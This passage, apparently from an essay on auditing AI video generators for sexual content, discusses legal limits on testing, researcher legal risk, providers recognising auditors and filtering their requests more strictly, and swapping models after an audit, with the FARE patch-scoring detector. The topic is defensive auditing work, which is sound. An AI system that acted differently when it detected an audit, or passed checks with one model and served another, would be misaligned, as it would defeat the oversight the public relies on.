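Some tests are illegal. Nobody outside a specially authorised body should try to make a system produce sexual images of a child, even to prove that it can. Reuters also avoided testing for full nudity of adults, so outsiders know least about the worst material. Providers could help by offering auditors a mode that runs every check, reports the decision and deletes the clip before anyone sees it. For sexual images of children, even this would need a legal basis, because the system might still generate a clip. A mode that checked only the request would avoid generating one.

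Terms of service are another obstacle. Fontana and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably broke X's rules, but say they used it only after X refused them official access. Their university's ethics board approved the study. Researchers also risk being sued. Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over an earlier study of hate speech on X, and although a court dismissed the case, an appeal was pending in January 2026. A company that wants credit for being open to audits should promise in writing not to sue or ban researchers who follow an agreed protocol.

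Private clips never appear in a public sample. Test requests can show whether an app would make a given kind of clip, but only the provider's logs can show how many people have asked for one.

The hardest problem is that a provider could recognise the auditor and apply a stricter filter to its requests. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test. Thousands of requests from a few new accounts, all paid for with the same card, are easy to spot. The auditor can instead spread requests over ordinary accounts and compare the results with those from accounts the provider knows are the auditor's. If the known accounts get many more refusals, the provider should have to explain the difference.

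A provider could also pass the audit with one model and then switch to a cheaper one. Yao and Juarez (2026), in *FARE*, developed a way to detect this for still images. During the audit, software learns the faint pixel patterns that the approved generator leaves, using 100,000 of its images. Later, it divides a new image into patches and gives each a score for how unlike the approved output it looks. The image's score is the average of its k most suspicious patches:

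s(x) = (1/k) · (a₍₁₎ + … + a₍ₖ₎).

The software rejects an image if its score exceeds a threshold that only 1% of genuine images exceed. One rejection is therefore weak evidence that the provider used another model, but several from a small batch would be hard to explain otherwise. A watermark couldn't replace this test, because the provider controls the watermark and could add the approved model's mark to another model's images.

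FARE would need adapting for video, and it can detect when a provider switches generators but not when it changes the filter. If the provider keeps the approved model and quietly loosens the filter, the pixels will look the same as they did at the audit. The weekly test requests are more likely to catch that change.
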